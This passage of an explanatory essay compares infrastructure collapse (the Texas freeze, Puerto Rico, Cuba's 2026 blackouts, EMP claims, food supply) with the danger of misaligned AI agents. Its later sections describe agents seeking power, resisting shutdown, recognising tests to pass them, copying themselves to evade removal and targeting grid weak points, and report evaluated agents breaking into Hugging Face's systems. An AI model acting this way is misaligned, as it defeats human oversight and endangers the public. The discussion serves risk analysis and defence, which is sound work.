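There is little evidence yet on whether the European rules work. Most member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the critical entities directive into national law, and organisations named in July 2026 don't have to finish their first risk assessments until 2027. The financial rules have been in force for less than two years. A drop in outages over that time would be weak evidence that they work, because serious outages are rare, and a rise in reports might only mean that firms had become better at reporting.

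After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in 2011, federal officials recommended that power companies protect their plants against the cold, but many did not. In the freeze of February 2021, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power and at least 210 died, according to federal investigators. The state then made winter protection compulsory, with inspections and fines, and the grid got through a severe cold spell in January 2024 without cutting off customers. The cold was less extreme that time, and Texas had added a lot of solar power and batteries, so the new rules don't account for all of the improvement. It is much clearer that the voluntary approach failed, because the companies had ten years to act on the advice.

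## Could a failure of infrastructure end a civilisation?

Spain and Portugal had power again within a day of the 2025 blackout. The Texas freeze of 2021 killed many people, but the state's government and economy survived it. Both were interruptions, in which people lose an essential service until somebody repairs or replaces it.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes a global collapse as a rapid change that leaves the world's economic and social systems unable to meet most people's basic material needs. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects, so a collapse becomes existential only if the survivors die out or never recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that recovery need not bring back today's institutions or technology.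 This applies to any disaster, although the paper is about AI.

### The fragile world hypothesis

In 2020, Manheim proposed that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until the possibility of a shock large enough to cause complete collapse "approaches certainty". He offered this as an addition to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019.

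Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are inventions that do both good and harm, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. As an example of a black ball, he imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. That world would be in great danger as long as policing was patchy, countries could not reliably act together, and at least a few people wanted to cause mass destruction.

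Manheim argued that a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because the white and grey technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another. The two hypotheses can both be true, but they call for different remedies. Better policing might stop someone from building a bomb, but it would not reduce fragility, which can cause a collapse without anyone intending harm. Manheim therefore wants research funders to favour technologies that make systems more resilient.

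The word "indefinitely" matters in his hypothesis because, even if fragility never increased, a fixed yearly chance of collapse would add up to near-certainty over a long enough time. The total stays small only if the chance keeps falling quickly. If it were 1 per cent this century and halved every century, the total over all future centuries would be less than 2 per cent. Manheim expects the chance to rise, although he thinks the risk is probably not critical yet.

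### What would have to be true

Manheim makes three assumptions about how individual systems develop, and says that his hypothesis fails if any of them is false.

He assumes that new technology will keep making at least one critical system, such as farming or communications, more efficient and less resilient. The evidence is mixed. The FAA's network let one remote site disrupt air traffic across the country, but North American transmission lines were becoming more reliable, at least until 2024. The assumption is easier to satisfy because it requires only one such system, but that system would then have to be able to bring down the others.

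He also assumes that economic growth won't make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford safety. That assumption has held so far. The United States is far richer than it was fifty years ago, but its utilities can still wait years for a large transformer.

His remaining assumption is that fragility is hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise. That was true of CrowdStrike's faulty file and the data centres in Virginia, but at Three Mile Island and in Ohio, people had failed to act on warnings about the relief valve and the trees.

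Manheim adds three preconditions for fragile systems to cause a collapse. One is that people cannot go back to something simpler, because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who knew it have left. An earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), describes a hypothetical case in which two network programs each need the other to start. Engineers could restart the network only with an older version, which they might have to send by post, but the postal service might also depend on the network.

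This precondition seems realistic for computer chips or satellites, which nobody could make with the tools of 1950, but less convincing for the things that keep people alive. Ukraine's crews closed their circuit breakers by hand, and the FAA fell back on 25-year-old routers. People who can boil river water and carry it home don't need to fully restore an old system, though a large city could not supply itself that way for long.

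Failures must also be rare enough for engineers to build several more layers on top of a flaw before it shows. Some flaws do last that long. Manheim notes that serious security holes can survive many versions of a program. But most infrastructure fails fairly often, and people learn from some of the failures. After the 2003 blackout, for example, American reliability standards became compulsory. There has been no long worldwide failure to learn from.

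The last precondition is that failures spread from one system to the next, or happen together because the systems share a weak point. Manheim's evidence for this is good. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut. Researchers later found that 12 to 13 per cent of the studied firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. Programmers learn to merge pieces of code that do the same job, which reduces errors but means that one remaining error can affect everything that uses the merged code. In an ecosystem, by contrast, several species often play similar roles, and a disease that kills one may spare the rest.

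These examples show that many companies can fail together, but not that essential systems on every continent could fail together and stay down. Even after CrowdStrike's update, most Windows computers kept working, and customers soon restored nearly all the others.

### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

Companies underinvest in resilience, but they do pay to prevent some failures. Manheim argues that this moderate investment can be dangerous because it makes failures rarer without eliminating them. Systems become more complex and more closely connected between failures, so the eventual failure is larger.

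Whether the investment in safety does more harm than good depends on how fast the damage from a failure grows with the time since the last one. Suppose a system fails every 10 years without the investment and every 50 years with it. If the damage is one unit for each year since the last failure, a failure causes 10 units of damage without the investment and 50 with it, and both average one unit a year. If the damage instead starts at one unit and doubles every decade, a failure causes 2 units without the investment and 32 with it. The averages are then 0.2 and 0.64 units a year, so the investment more than triples the harm. If the damage soon levels off, the investment is well worth making.

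Even when the averages are equal, one failure of 50 units may be worse than five of 10, because a society might recover from each of the smaller ones but not from the large one.

Some evidence supports Manheim's argument. In simulations that Carreras and colleagues published in 2003, some measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more likely. American foresters spent much of the twentieth century putting out every fire they could, which let dead wood build up and contributed to bigger fires later. Air travel is a counterexample. Fatal crashes have become much rarer without becoming correspondingly larger, partly because investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and partly because one crash doesn't bring down other aircraft. The danger is probably greatest when people suppress small failures without learning from them, and deliberate tests like Netflix's can reduce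 it.

### When complexity stops paying

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave another reason to expect complex societies to fail. He argued that a society solves problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, all of which it has to pay for. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less. For instance, a kingdom's first irrigation canal waters the best land, while its tenth costs more to dig and waters poor land. In his account, the society eventually spends so much on upkeep that it has no reserves for a bad harvest or an invasion, and some of its people would be better off without it.

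Rome was one of his main examples. Its early conquests paid for themselves in plunder. Later emperors had to fund the defence of the same territory from taxes on farming, and they gradually reduced the silver in the main silver coin until it contained almost none.

Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, which need not mean that most people die. In Manheim's theory, complexity can look beneficial right up to the failure, whereas Tainter would expect a warning, as each new layer takes more resources and achieves less. He and two colleagues reported in 2010 that the number of American patents per inventor had fallen by about a fifth since the 1970s. That fits his theory, but patents are a crude measure of innovation, and nobody has found a good way to measure how much a whole society benefits from complexity. A new source of energy can also make complexity worthwhile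 again, as coal did.

He thought that no modern country could collapse alone, because its neighbours would support it or take it over. A future collapse would therefore have to be global.

Arnscheidt and colleagues explain how such a failure might come about. A hazard, such as a solar storm, triggers it. Vulnerability, such as a shortage of spare transformers, determines how much harm the hazard can do. The harm can then grow through amplification, for example when a power cut stops the water pumps and the lack of water closes hospitals. They also describe latent risk, which exists now but matters only after something else has gone wrong. For example, if farmers forget how to work without machines, the loss of skill causes no harm until the machines stop.

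Some researchers think the world has become more vulnerable because it is more connected, less diverse, and more reliant on systems that no individual fully understands. In one thought experiment, a hundred ladders lean against a wall. If someone ties them together, each is much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. Trade similarly lets a country with a bad harvest buy food elsewhere, but it also leaves many countries dependent on the same few exporters.

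This is a way of organising the problem, not an estimate of its likelihood. Arnscheidt and colleagues say that researchers know neither the full range of outcomes nor their probabilities. One of their examples of amplification is the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, which cost billions of dollars in trade, but crews freed it in six days. Arnscheidt and colleagues set their rough threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10 per cent of humanity, now more than 800 million people.

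### What long outages have done

Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid on 20 September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The official death toll stayed at 64 for most of that time. To include people who died later or indirectly, a team at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people had died by February 2018 than would normally be expected. These excess deaths were about 0.09 per cent of the population and raised total deaths 22 per cent above the expected number.

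Harvard researchers and others surveyed 3,299 households in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. The plausible range was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the estimate rested on 38 deaths in those households. The survey's details are more useful than this estimate. Households went without electricity for an average of 84 days and without water for 68, and families attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. The power failure can't explain all of this harm, since the storm also blocked roads and wrecked houses.

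Puerto Rico had a lot of outside help. Ships brought food, fuel and generators, and crews came from the mainland to rebuild the power lines. About 8 per cent of the population left. If the mainland had lost its own power that autumn, far more people would probably have died.

Cuba has had less help and a longer crisis. The United States imposed an oil embargo on 30 January 2026, according to *UN warns of worsening humanitarian crisis in Cuba amid energy shortages* (Guldogan, 2026). Cuba also lost its free oil from Venezuela after American forces captured that country's president, Nicolás Maduro. Infobae's *La ONU alerta que los apagones en Cuba ponen en riesgo* (2026) reports that Cuban power stations met 45 per cent of demand in January and less than a third in August.

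Cuba's national grid collapsed completely eight times in 2026 up to the end of October, according to TV Azteca's *Crisis energética en Cuba* (2026). The latest collapse was on 18 September, when two power lines failed in Matanzas province. ETV Bharat's *Cuba Hit With Another Blackout* (2026) calls it "at least the sixth" since January. Engineers restarted the grid from small, separately powered areas, and by dusk 5 per cent of Havana's customers had electricity again.

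A healthy grid should survive the loss of a line or two, but Cuba's has no spare capacity. In September about 1,300 MW was available to meet demand of 2,850 to 3,300 MW, and the state utility said that more than 1,200 MW stood idle for lack of imported fuel. Fuel would have closed at least 60 per cent of the gap. Old and broken plants accounted for much of the rest. After a fire at one of them on 16 October, the utility expected to cut off 75.5 per cent of the country at the evening peak, the worst figure since it began publishing them in 2022, according to Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026). The American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, blames years of underinvestment, and the Cuban government blames the embargo. Both explanations have some merit, but the sharp fall in supply came after oil imports stopped.

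The power cuts disrupted other services, much as Arnscheidt and colleagues would expect. Infobae's *Así ha cambiado el modo de vida en las casas cubanas* (2026) reports that 2.68 million people had problems with their piped water on 3 November, and that electrical faults caused 66 per cent of the cases. More than 100,000 patients were waiting for postponed operations in May. In Infobae's *La ONU alerta de que los apagones en Cuba han agravado* (2026), a UN official described hospital staff carrying water upstairs during births because the pumps had stopped. Briotti's *Nella Cuba senza elettricità i bambini muoiono* (2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said food production had fallen by 60 per cent and infant mortality had doubled to 9.9 deaths per 1,000 births. Infant mortality had already risen from about 4 in 2018 to about 7 in 2024, so the embargo can't explain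 the whole increase.

Cubans have adapted, but with great hardship. Families cook, charge phones and pump water into rooftop tanks in the few hours they have power. The human rights group Cubalex reported 766 protests in the first half of the year, but the government remained in control. On 1 December the grid still could not meet demand, and The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) reports that the utility gave no date for an end to the cuts.

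Cuba shows that a society of more than nine million people can last for months with a third of the electricity it needs, but food, medicine and money still arrive there from abroad. We can't tell from its case what would happen without them, or with no electricity at all.

### Would nine in ten Americans die in a year without power?

People who campaign for a stronger grid often say that a year-long national blackout would kill 90 per cent of Americans. The figure comes from discussions of electromagnetic pulse (EMP), in which a nuclear explosion high above the ground releases a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area.

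The estimate that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack could kill 90 per cent of Americans comes from a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 10 July 2008. The witness, William Graham, chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study such attacks. *Millions of Americans Could Die*, in The National Interest, recounts that Representative Roscoe Bartlett told him about an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90 per cent of the population is dead after a year. Only 25,000 people are still alive in New York City in the story, according to *First Truths* (2016), from High Frontier, a group that campaigns for missile defence. Graham replied that the 90 per cent figure was in the right range. He reasoned that the remaining 10 per cent would be 30 million people, roughly what a rural economy without modern infrastructure could support.

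The number gained authority as people repeated it. According to Power Magazine, R. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that one estimate put deaths at two-thirds of the population and another at 90 per cent, and he mentioned the commission's 2008 report. That report warned that many people might die but did not calculate either figure. Lowell Wood, a commission member, said it had estimated tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more".

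In 2017 the commission again compared a long blackout with the 1800s, when the country had fewer than 60 million people, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. Sixty million would have been about 18 per cent of the 2017 population, so even this comparison suggests a death toll nearer 80 per cent than 90. It is also a poor guide to how many people the land can feed, because in the 1880s the American population was growing quickly and the country exported large amounts of grain. But most Americans then lived in the countryside and knew how to farm, and they had millions of working horses. A modern city would run short of clean water within days, long before anyone could harvest a crop.

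The 90 per cent figure is therefore a guess that began in fiction. Nobody can rule out an enormous death toll if the whole country had no power for a year and no help from abroad. The proportion of people who died in Puerto Rico was about a thousandth of the 90 per cent figure, but conditions there were far better.

It is also doubtful that an EMP attack would cause such a blackout. Physics Today's *US electricity grid still vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses* reports that in 1962 an American test explosion 400 km above the Pacific made street lights fail and tripped circuit breakers in Hawaii, 1,400 km away. The explosion did not black out the islands, though electronics were less common and probably less delicate then. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, concluded in 2019 that an attack could cause a regional blackout but was unlikely to destroy large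 numbers of transformers. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) objects that the institute modelled an explosion at 200 km, and says that one at 75 km would produce a much stronger initial pulse.

### Could people eat without industry?

A collapse would be most deadly if it stopped farmers from growing food, since most people now depend on crops that need factory-made fertiliser, fuel and machinery. In 2024, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall if the world lost its electricity and industry. In the first year, with farmers rationing their supplies, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the supplies ran out, the losses would reach 35 to 48 per cent. Some parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would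 lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial products.

These losses may be survivable because people don't eat most of the maize they grow. A 2013 study by Emily Cassidy and colleagues found that of every 100 calories the world grows in crops, people eat about 55 directly. Another 36 go to animals, which return only about 4 as meat, milk and eggs, and the rest go mostly to biofuel. People therefore get about 59 calories out of every 100. If all crops suffered the larger losses, 52 to 65 would remain. That is roughly what people eat now, provided that they slaughtered most of their livestock and ate the grain themselves.

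Other researchers, including the engineer David Denkenberger, have suggested further measures, such as wasting less food and fishing from boats with sails. Getting the food to people would be difficult. Without trucks or refrigeration, a surplus in Iowa could not reach Los Angeles, and governments that feared hunger at home would probably ban exports. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that such bans usually push food prices even higher. The crop estimates also don't cover the months before the first new harvest. World grain stocks would last perhaps three or four months at normal use, and China holds around half of those stocks.

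The land could probably feed most people, but nobody has shown that governments could organise this in time, so hundreds of millions might starve even if the world grew enough food.

### Could the survivors recover?

An infrastructure failure alone is very unlikely to cause extinction. If 90 per cent of humanity died, about 800 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. They would be spread over every inhabited continent, and some already grow most of their own food.

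Suppose that only 100 self-sufficient communities survived, each with a 90 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them would die out would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. As with duplicate pumps, the risk is higher if a single cause can affect them all. A pandemic or the cold and darkness after a nuclear war could do so, but a grid failure would not change the soil or the climate.

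Manheim accepted in his 2018 draft that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total loss of food supplies, but he worried about what people would do to one another. A slow collapse would bring shortages first, and desperate groups or governments might attack anyone who still had food. If an infrastructure failure led to nuclear war, the war could be far more dangerous than the failure.

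A permanent setback is harder to rule out than extinction, although the survivors would have libraries, many engineers and millions of broken machines to study. They would also know that things like vaccines and electric motors are possible, which their ancestors had to discover. Metal would be easier to get than in earlier centuries because people could salvage it from ruined cities. Europe lost at least a third of its people to the Black Death in the fourteenth century and recovered, but its tools and farmland were undamaged.

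Energy could be a bigger obstacle. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that people have already burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels, so a second industrial revolution might not be able to start with cheap coal as the first did. Survivors could use charcoal, water wheels and the coal that remains near the surface in some places. But no society has ever industrialised mainly on charcoal and water power, so it is hard to say whether rebuilding would take decades or many centuries. Arnscheidt and colleagues also think that small, scattered groups might be unable to cooperate well enough to survive, even with enough people to avoid inbreeding.

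## How does this danger differ from an AI agent with its own goals?

A collapsed power grid does not resist the engineers trying to restart it, though they may lack fuel or transformers, and people may die during the delay. Some researchers worry about AI agents that might resist human intervention. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards an objective. Its goal is misaligned if its makers or users did not intend that objective, and it might then work against anyone who tried to stop it.

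In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up or contain but "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". A crashed aircraft or a melted reactor can do enormous damage, but the damage is passive. Carlsmith thinks a capable agent with the wrong objective could use its abilities to stop people from correcting it, and that this is the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to become an existential catastrophe.

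### What would make an agent dangerous?

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that combine three properties. One is advanced capability, which means a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. A system that excelled at hacking could be dangerous even if it couldn't do chemistry.

Agentic planning means that a system uses a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of an objective, and carries them out. The game-playing program AlphaZero does this in a small way, since it chooses each chess move by working out what might follow. A thermostat does not do this, nor does a program that writes an excellent business plan on request but does not carry it out.

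An AI system has strategic awareness if the model of the world it uses to plan covers the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computers or tried to stop its operators from turning it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

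Power here means whatever helps with a wide range of objectives, such as money, energy, computers and influence. Suppose an agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of 100, and the agent can currently bring about five of them. There is a 5 per cent chance that its favourite is one of those five. If more money or computers would let it bring about 50, the chance rises to 50 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the favourite outcome is a cure for cancer or a record number of paper clips. Staying switched on also helps with almost any objective, because an agent can achieve very little once its operators turn it off. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same few things.

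OpenAI saw a simple version of this behaviour when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. Carlsmith recognises that this is modest evidence. The game was simple, it isn't clear how much the players planned, and nobody had tried to discourage them from taking things.

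An agent can also have a misaligned goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that should send electricity to two towns but sends it to only one during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm in the other town, but engineers could take the system off the grid and fix it. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal.

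An agent with a reason to seek power may not do so. People have the same reason, and most of them don't seek power. Carlsmith replies that gaining power usually takes too much effort for them. Few people will devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, he says, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He accepts that training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, since developers will penalise power-seeking whenever they see it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the mathematical results in this area describe the best possible decision-makers in particular models, and that trained systems may not behave like them.

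In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He called the original estimate subjective and highly unstable.

### The two dangers side by side

Infrastructure mostly does harm when it stops working. People who depend on a water supply, for example, suffer when the taps run dry. An AI agent with its own goals could do harm while everything works. Carlsmith's list of routes to power includes theft and manipulation, but also ordinary trade. An agent that runs on computers needs electricity and chip factories too, so it would often have a reason to keep them running. A country could therefore be losing control of its affairs even if it had very few outages.

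Countermeasures also work differently. When grid operators disconnect some customers to stop the frequency from falling, the result depends on physics, and engineers can in principle calculate it in advance. They may get it wrong, but the same action in the same conditions will have the same effect next time. An agent with its own goals, however, can look for another route when one is blocked. Even training can fail in this way. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people would detect.

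Ordinary faults can stay hidden for a long time, and one in CrowdStrike's software went unnoticed for almost five months. But that fault was there whether or not anyone was looking for it, so a better test would have exposed it. An agent with strategic awareness might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

Evolution has produced similar behaviour without any planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. His program measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying whenever they were in the test environment. Ofria made the test harder to recognise, and they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some fast copiers got through. This evasion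 arose through mutation and selection alone, and a system that understood why people were testing it might be considerably better at evading tests.

The two dangers also differ in how much an incomplete repair achieves. When crews have restored 99 per cent of a grid's substations, most customers have power again. Removing 99 per cent of the copies an agent has made of itself may achieve nothing, because any remaining copy could make more. If there are 200 copies on computers around the world, and investigators have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, there is an 87 per cent chance that they miss at least one.

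This difference also affects recovery from a collapse. If the survivors threatened an agent's plans, it could go after every scattered community, so the communities' fates would no longer be independent.

Aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from crashes. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison for a capable agent, because people might be unable to contain even a single escape. He expects some warnings, since weaker systems will probably misbehave first, in places where people can correct them. But people may recognise a problem and still not know how to solve it. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so visible failures might become rarer while the underlying problem remained. Carlsmith thinks humanity might well contain such failures, perhaps through worldwide bans that would seem unthinkable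 today, but he doesn't think this is guaranteed.

### Random faults and chosen ones

Most infrastructure failures happen by chance, while an agent can choose where to cause one. Suppose a grid has 200 lines, which make 19,900 possible pairs, and the whole grid would go down if both lines failed in any of 20 of those pairs, or about one in a thousand. If two random lines fail together ten times a year, they will be a dangerous pair about once a century. The operators may reasonably decide to spend their money elsewhere.

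An agent whose plan required a blackout could search for a pair of components whose loss would cause one, rather than wait a century for such a pair to fail by chance. If it needed one second to calculate the effect of losing each pair, it could check every pair in about five and a half hours, then start by disabling a dangerous one.

The grid's own engineers can run the same calculation before an agent does, but how much they gain from acting on it depends on which danger they face. Protecting ten of the 20 dangerous pairs makes random collapses half as frequent, but it helps very little against an agent that can find and reach the other ten. Against that agent, they would have to protect all 20 pairs and then start on groups of three lines, of which there are about 1.3 million. The example gives the agent two large advantages: an accurate model of the grid and a way to disconnect any line.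 Operators who can deny it either one are much safer.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found a similar contrast in networks where most points have only a few links but a small number of hubs have a great many. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* explains that in this kind of research, an "error" removes points at random and an "attack" removes the best-connected points.

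Albert, Jeong and Barabási found that removing up to 2.5 per cent of the internet's points at random did not affect its diameter, the average number of links on the shortest route between two points. The real failure rate of internet routers was only 0.33 per cent. But when they removed the best-connected points of such networks, the diameter rose quickly and the networks broke into isolated fragments. The World Wide Web kept one large connected group even when many points failed at random, but it abruptly broke up when they removed the best-connected 6.7 per cent.

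Hubs explain both results. If a network has 10,000 points and 100 of them are hubs, removing 100 points at random will remove one hub on average, while an attacker can choose to remove all 100 hubs. A design that copes very well with accidents can therefore cope poorly with deliberate attacks.

These results apply only loosely to power grids. Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, notes that robustness almost always depends partly on how a system behaves over time, whereas this work covers only the pattern of links. That pattern doesn't show which lines are near their limits, so someone who attacked the best-connected substations might do less damage than the results suggest. An agent might do more if it could calculate the power flows.

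### Pathogens, malware and human attackers

Several familiar dangers fall between a passive failure and an agent that plans. Bacteria, for example, adapt to countermeasures without planning. When doctors use an antibiotic, most of the bacteria die and the resistant ones multiply. But evolution has no foresight, so people can sometimes eradicate a pathogen. Vaccination eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, before any strain evolved to escape the vaccine.

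Malicious software can copy itself and hide, but it usually follows instructions that its author wrote beforehand. Stuxnet, which is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010 while showing the operators normal readings. It could not invent a response to a defence that its programmers had not foreseen, although they could write a new version.

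Human attackers do plan. The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 also disabled the operators' remote controls to make the power harder to restore. But human attackers can't copy themselves, they need sleep, and the police can arrest them. Most also have families who need electricity and water, which gives them some reason not to destroy everything.

Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses closer comparisons to an AI agent with its own goals than nuclear contamination is, though he says they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. He suggests that computer security may be the nearest existing field, because its practitioners already have to anticipate an opponent's next move, though they have much less experience with opponents more capable than themselves.

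### Which remedies carry over?

The remedies for technological dependence that work best against an AI agent with its own goals are those that limit damage regardless of its cause. A hand-operated switch or a full water tank helps as much after an attack as after a faulty update, provided the agent can't reach it. The same is true of limits on how far one part of a system can affect the rest, such as a cap on the number of messages a single radio site can send.

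The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend similar limits for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One is the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access needed for the task. They also suggest circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people reverse an AI system's actions.

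Remedies that rely on the statistics of past failures are less effective against an agent with its own goals. Two identical pumps protect a city if they rarely fail together, but an agent that can disable one can probably disable the other in the same way. A backup of a different design is better, because the agent then needs a second method. Staged releases also lose some of their value, because good behaviour in the early stages is weaker evidence if the agent can tell that it is in an early stage.

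Monitoring matters more against an agent than against a random fault. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting past a barrier each time it tries. If nobody notices the failed attempts, it will eventually get through. If each failed attempt has a 10 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shuts the agent down, its chance of ever getting through is about 9 per cent. Raising the chance of an alert to 50 per cent reduces this to about 2 per cent. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the shutdown works and that the agent learns nothing from its failures.

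Some remedies for agents don't apply to a power grid. Developers can try to shape an agent's objectives, keep its abilities narrow, or change what it stands to gain. Carlsmith compares this last approach to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The client pays him for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. This arrangement works well between people of roughly equal ability, but it would be less reassuring if the contractor could break into the account unnoticed.

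### Is AI a technology like any other?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject much of this comparison. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They see a misbehaving AI system as one more kind of technical failure, and resilience as the right overall response.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power it has. A capable system gains power only if it gets access to money, machines or important decisions, and they think people can control that access. Researchers who fear superintelligent AI tend to be pessimistic about controlling access, and concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor call attempts to make models refuse misuse "extremely brittle", and want the main defences to be outside the model.

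They also expect companies to weed out dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that misread instructions so badly would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody would knowingly deploy a system that was obviously useless or out of control. He worries about one that is very useful and passes its tests, perhaps because it recognises them. Narayanan and Kapoor's filter would catch the careless robot but might miss a deceptive agent. They answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders have advantages because they can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to catch it, and add layers of protection around it. That is reasonable if detection improves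 as fast as deception, but nobody has established that it does. Testing also carries some risk. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 is a similar case. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but this figure reflected the limits of their measurements, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject numerical estimates like Carlsmith's, because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but it doesn't make the risk small, and there is no agreed probability for a worldwide infrastructure collapse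 either.

They acknowledge that their evidence on competition is mixed. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. Social media companies faced much weaker pressure, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation system caused a particular harm. An agent that concealed its effects would probably be closer to the social media case, because the harm it caused would be harder to trace than a car hitting someone in the street.

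Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for critical infrastructure, would help against both dangers. The two sides disagree about how many people should have powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide availability, because if many applications rely on one model, a flaw in it can affect all of them. Someone who mainly fears agents has reason to want fewer models in fewer hands. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that wide availability could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

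### Accident, misuse and structure

Dividing failures into those that happen by chance and those that someone or something chooses may leave out a large part of the problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made this objection to a similar division between accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes accidents as the result of a system behaving in an unintended way, and misuse as the result of people using it maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, meaning the incentives and relationships in which people use a technology. They asked, for example, whether the technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes competitors think the winner will take everything.

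GovAI's summary of the article gives nuclear deterrence as one area where AI might be destabilising without fitting either category. Suppose two countries each rely on hidden submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and AI makes the submarines easier to find. Each government might fear losing its missiles in a surprise attack and prepare to launch sooner. War would be more likely, even though every system was working correctly and nobody was misusing one.

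Structural causes are common in ordinary infrastructure too. A water company might leave out backup generators because its customers would bear most of the losses from a power cut. That is neither a technical mistake nor an attack. Structural causes can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber had the car's automatic emergency braking switched off whenever its computer was driving. An investigator could blame the disabled braking alone, or could also ask why Uber accepted the risk for a smoother ride. Narayanan and Kapoor say Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture.

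Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that a list of faults and attackers misses structural causes such as competition. But these causes mostly explain why failures become likely, so we still need to distinguish a passive failure from an agent with its own goals. Competition can lead a utility to keep too few spare transformers or an AI company to cut its testing short, and better incentives would reduce both dangers. Once something has gone wrong, though, responders need to know whether the system will resist them, and they can't learn that from the incentives that led to the failure.

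### Does the machine need goals of its own?

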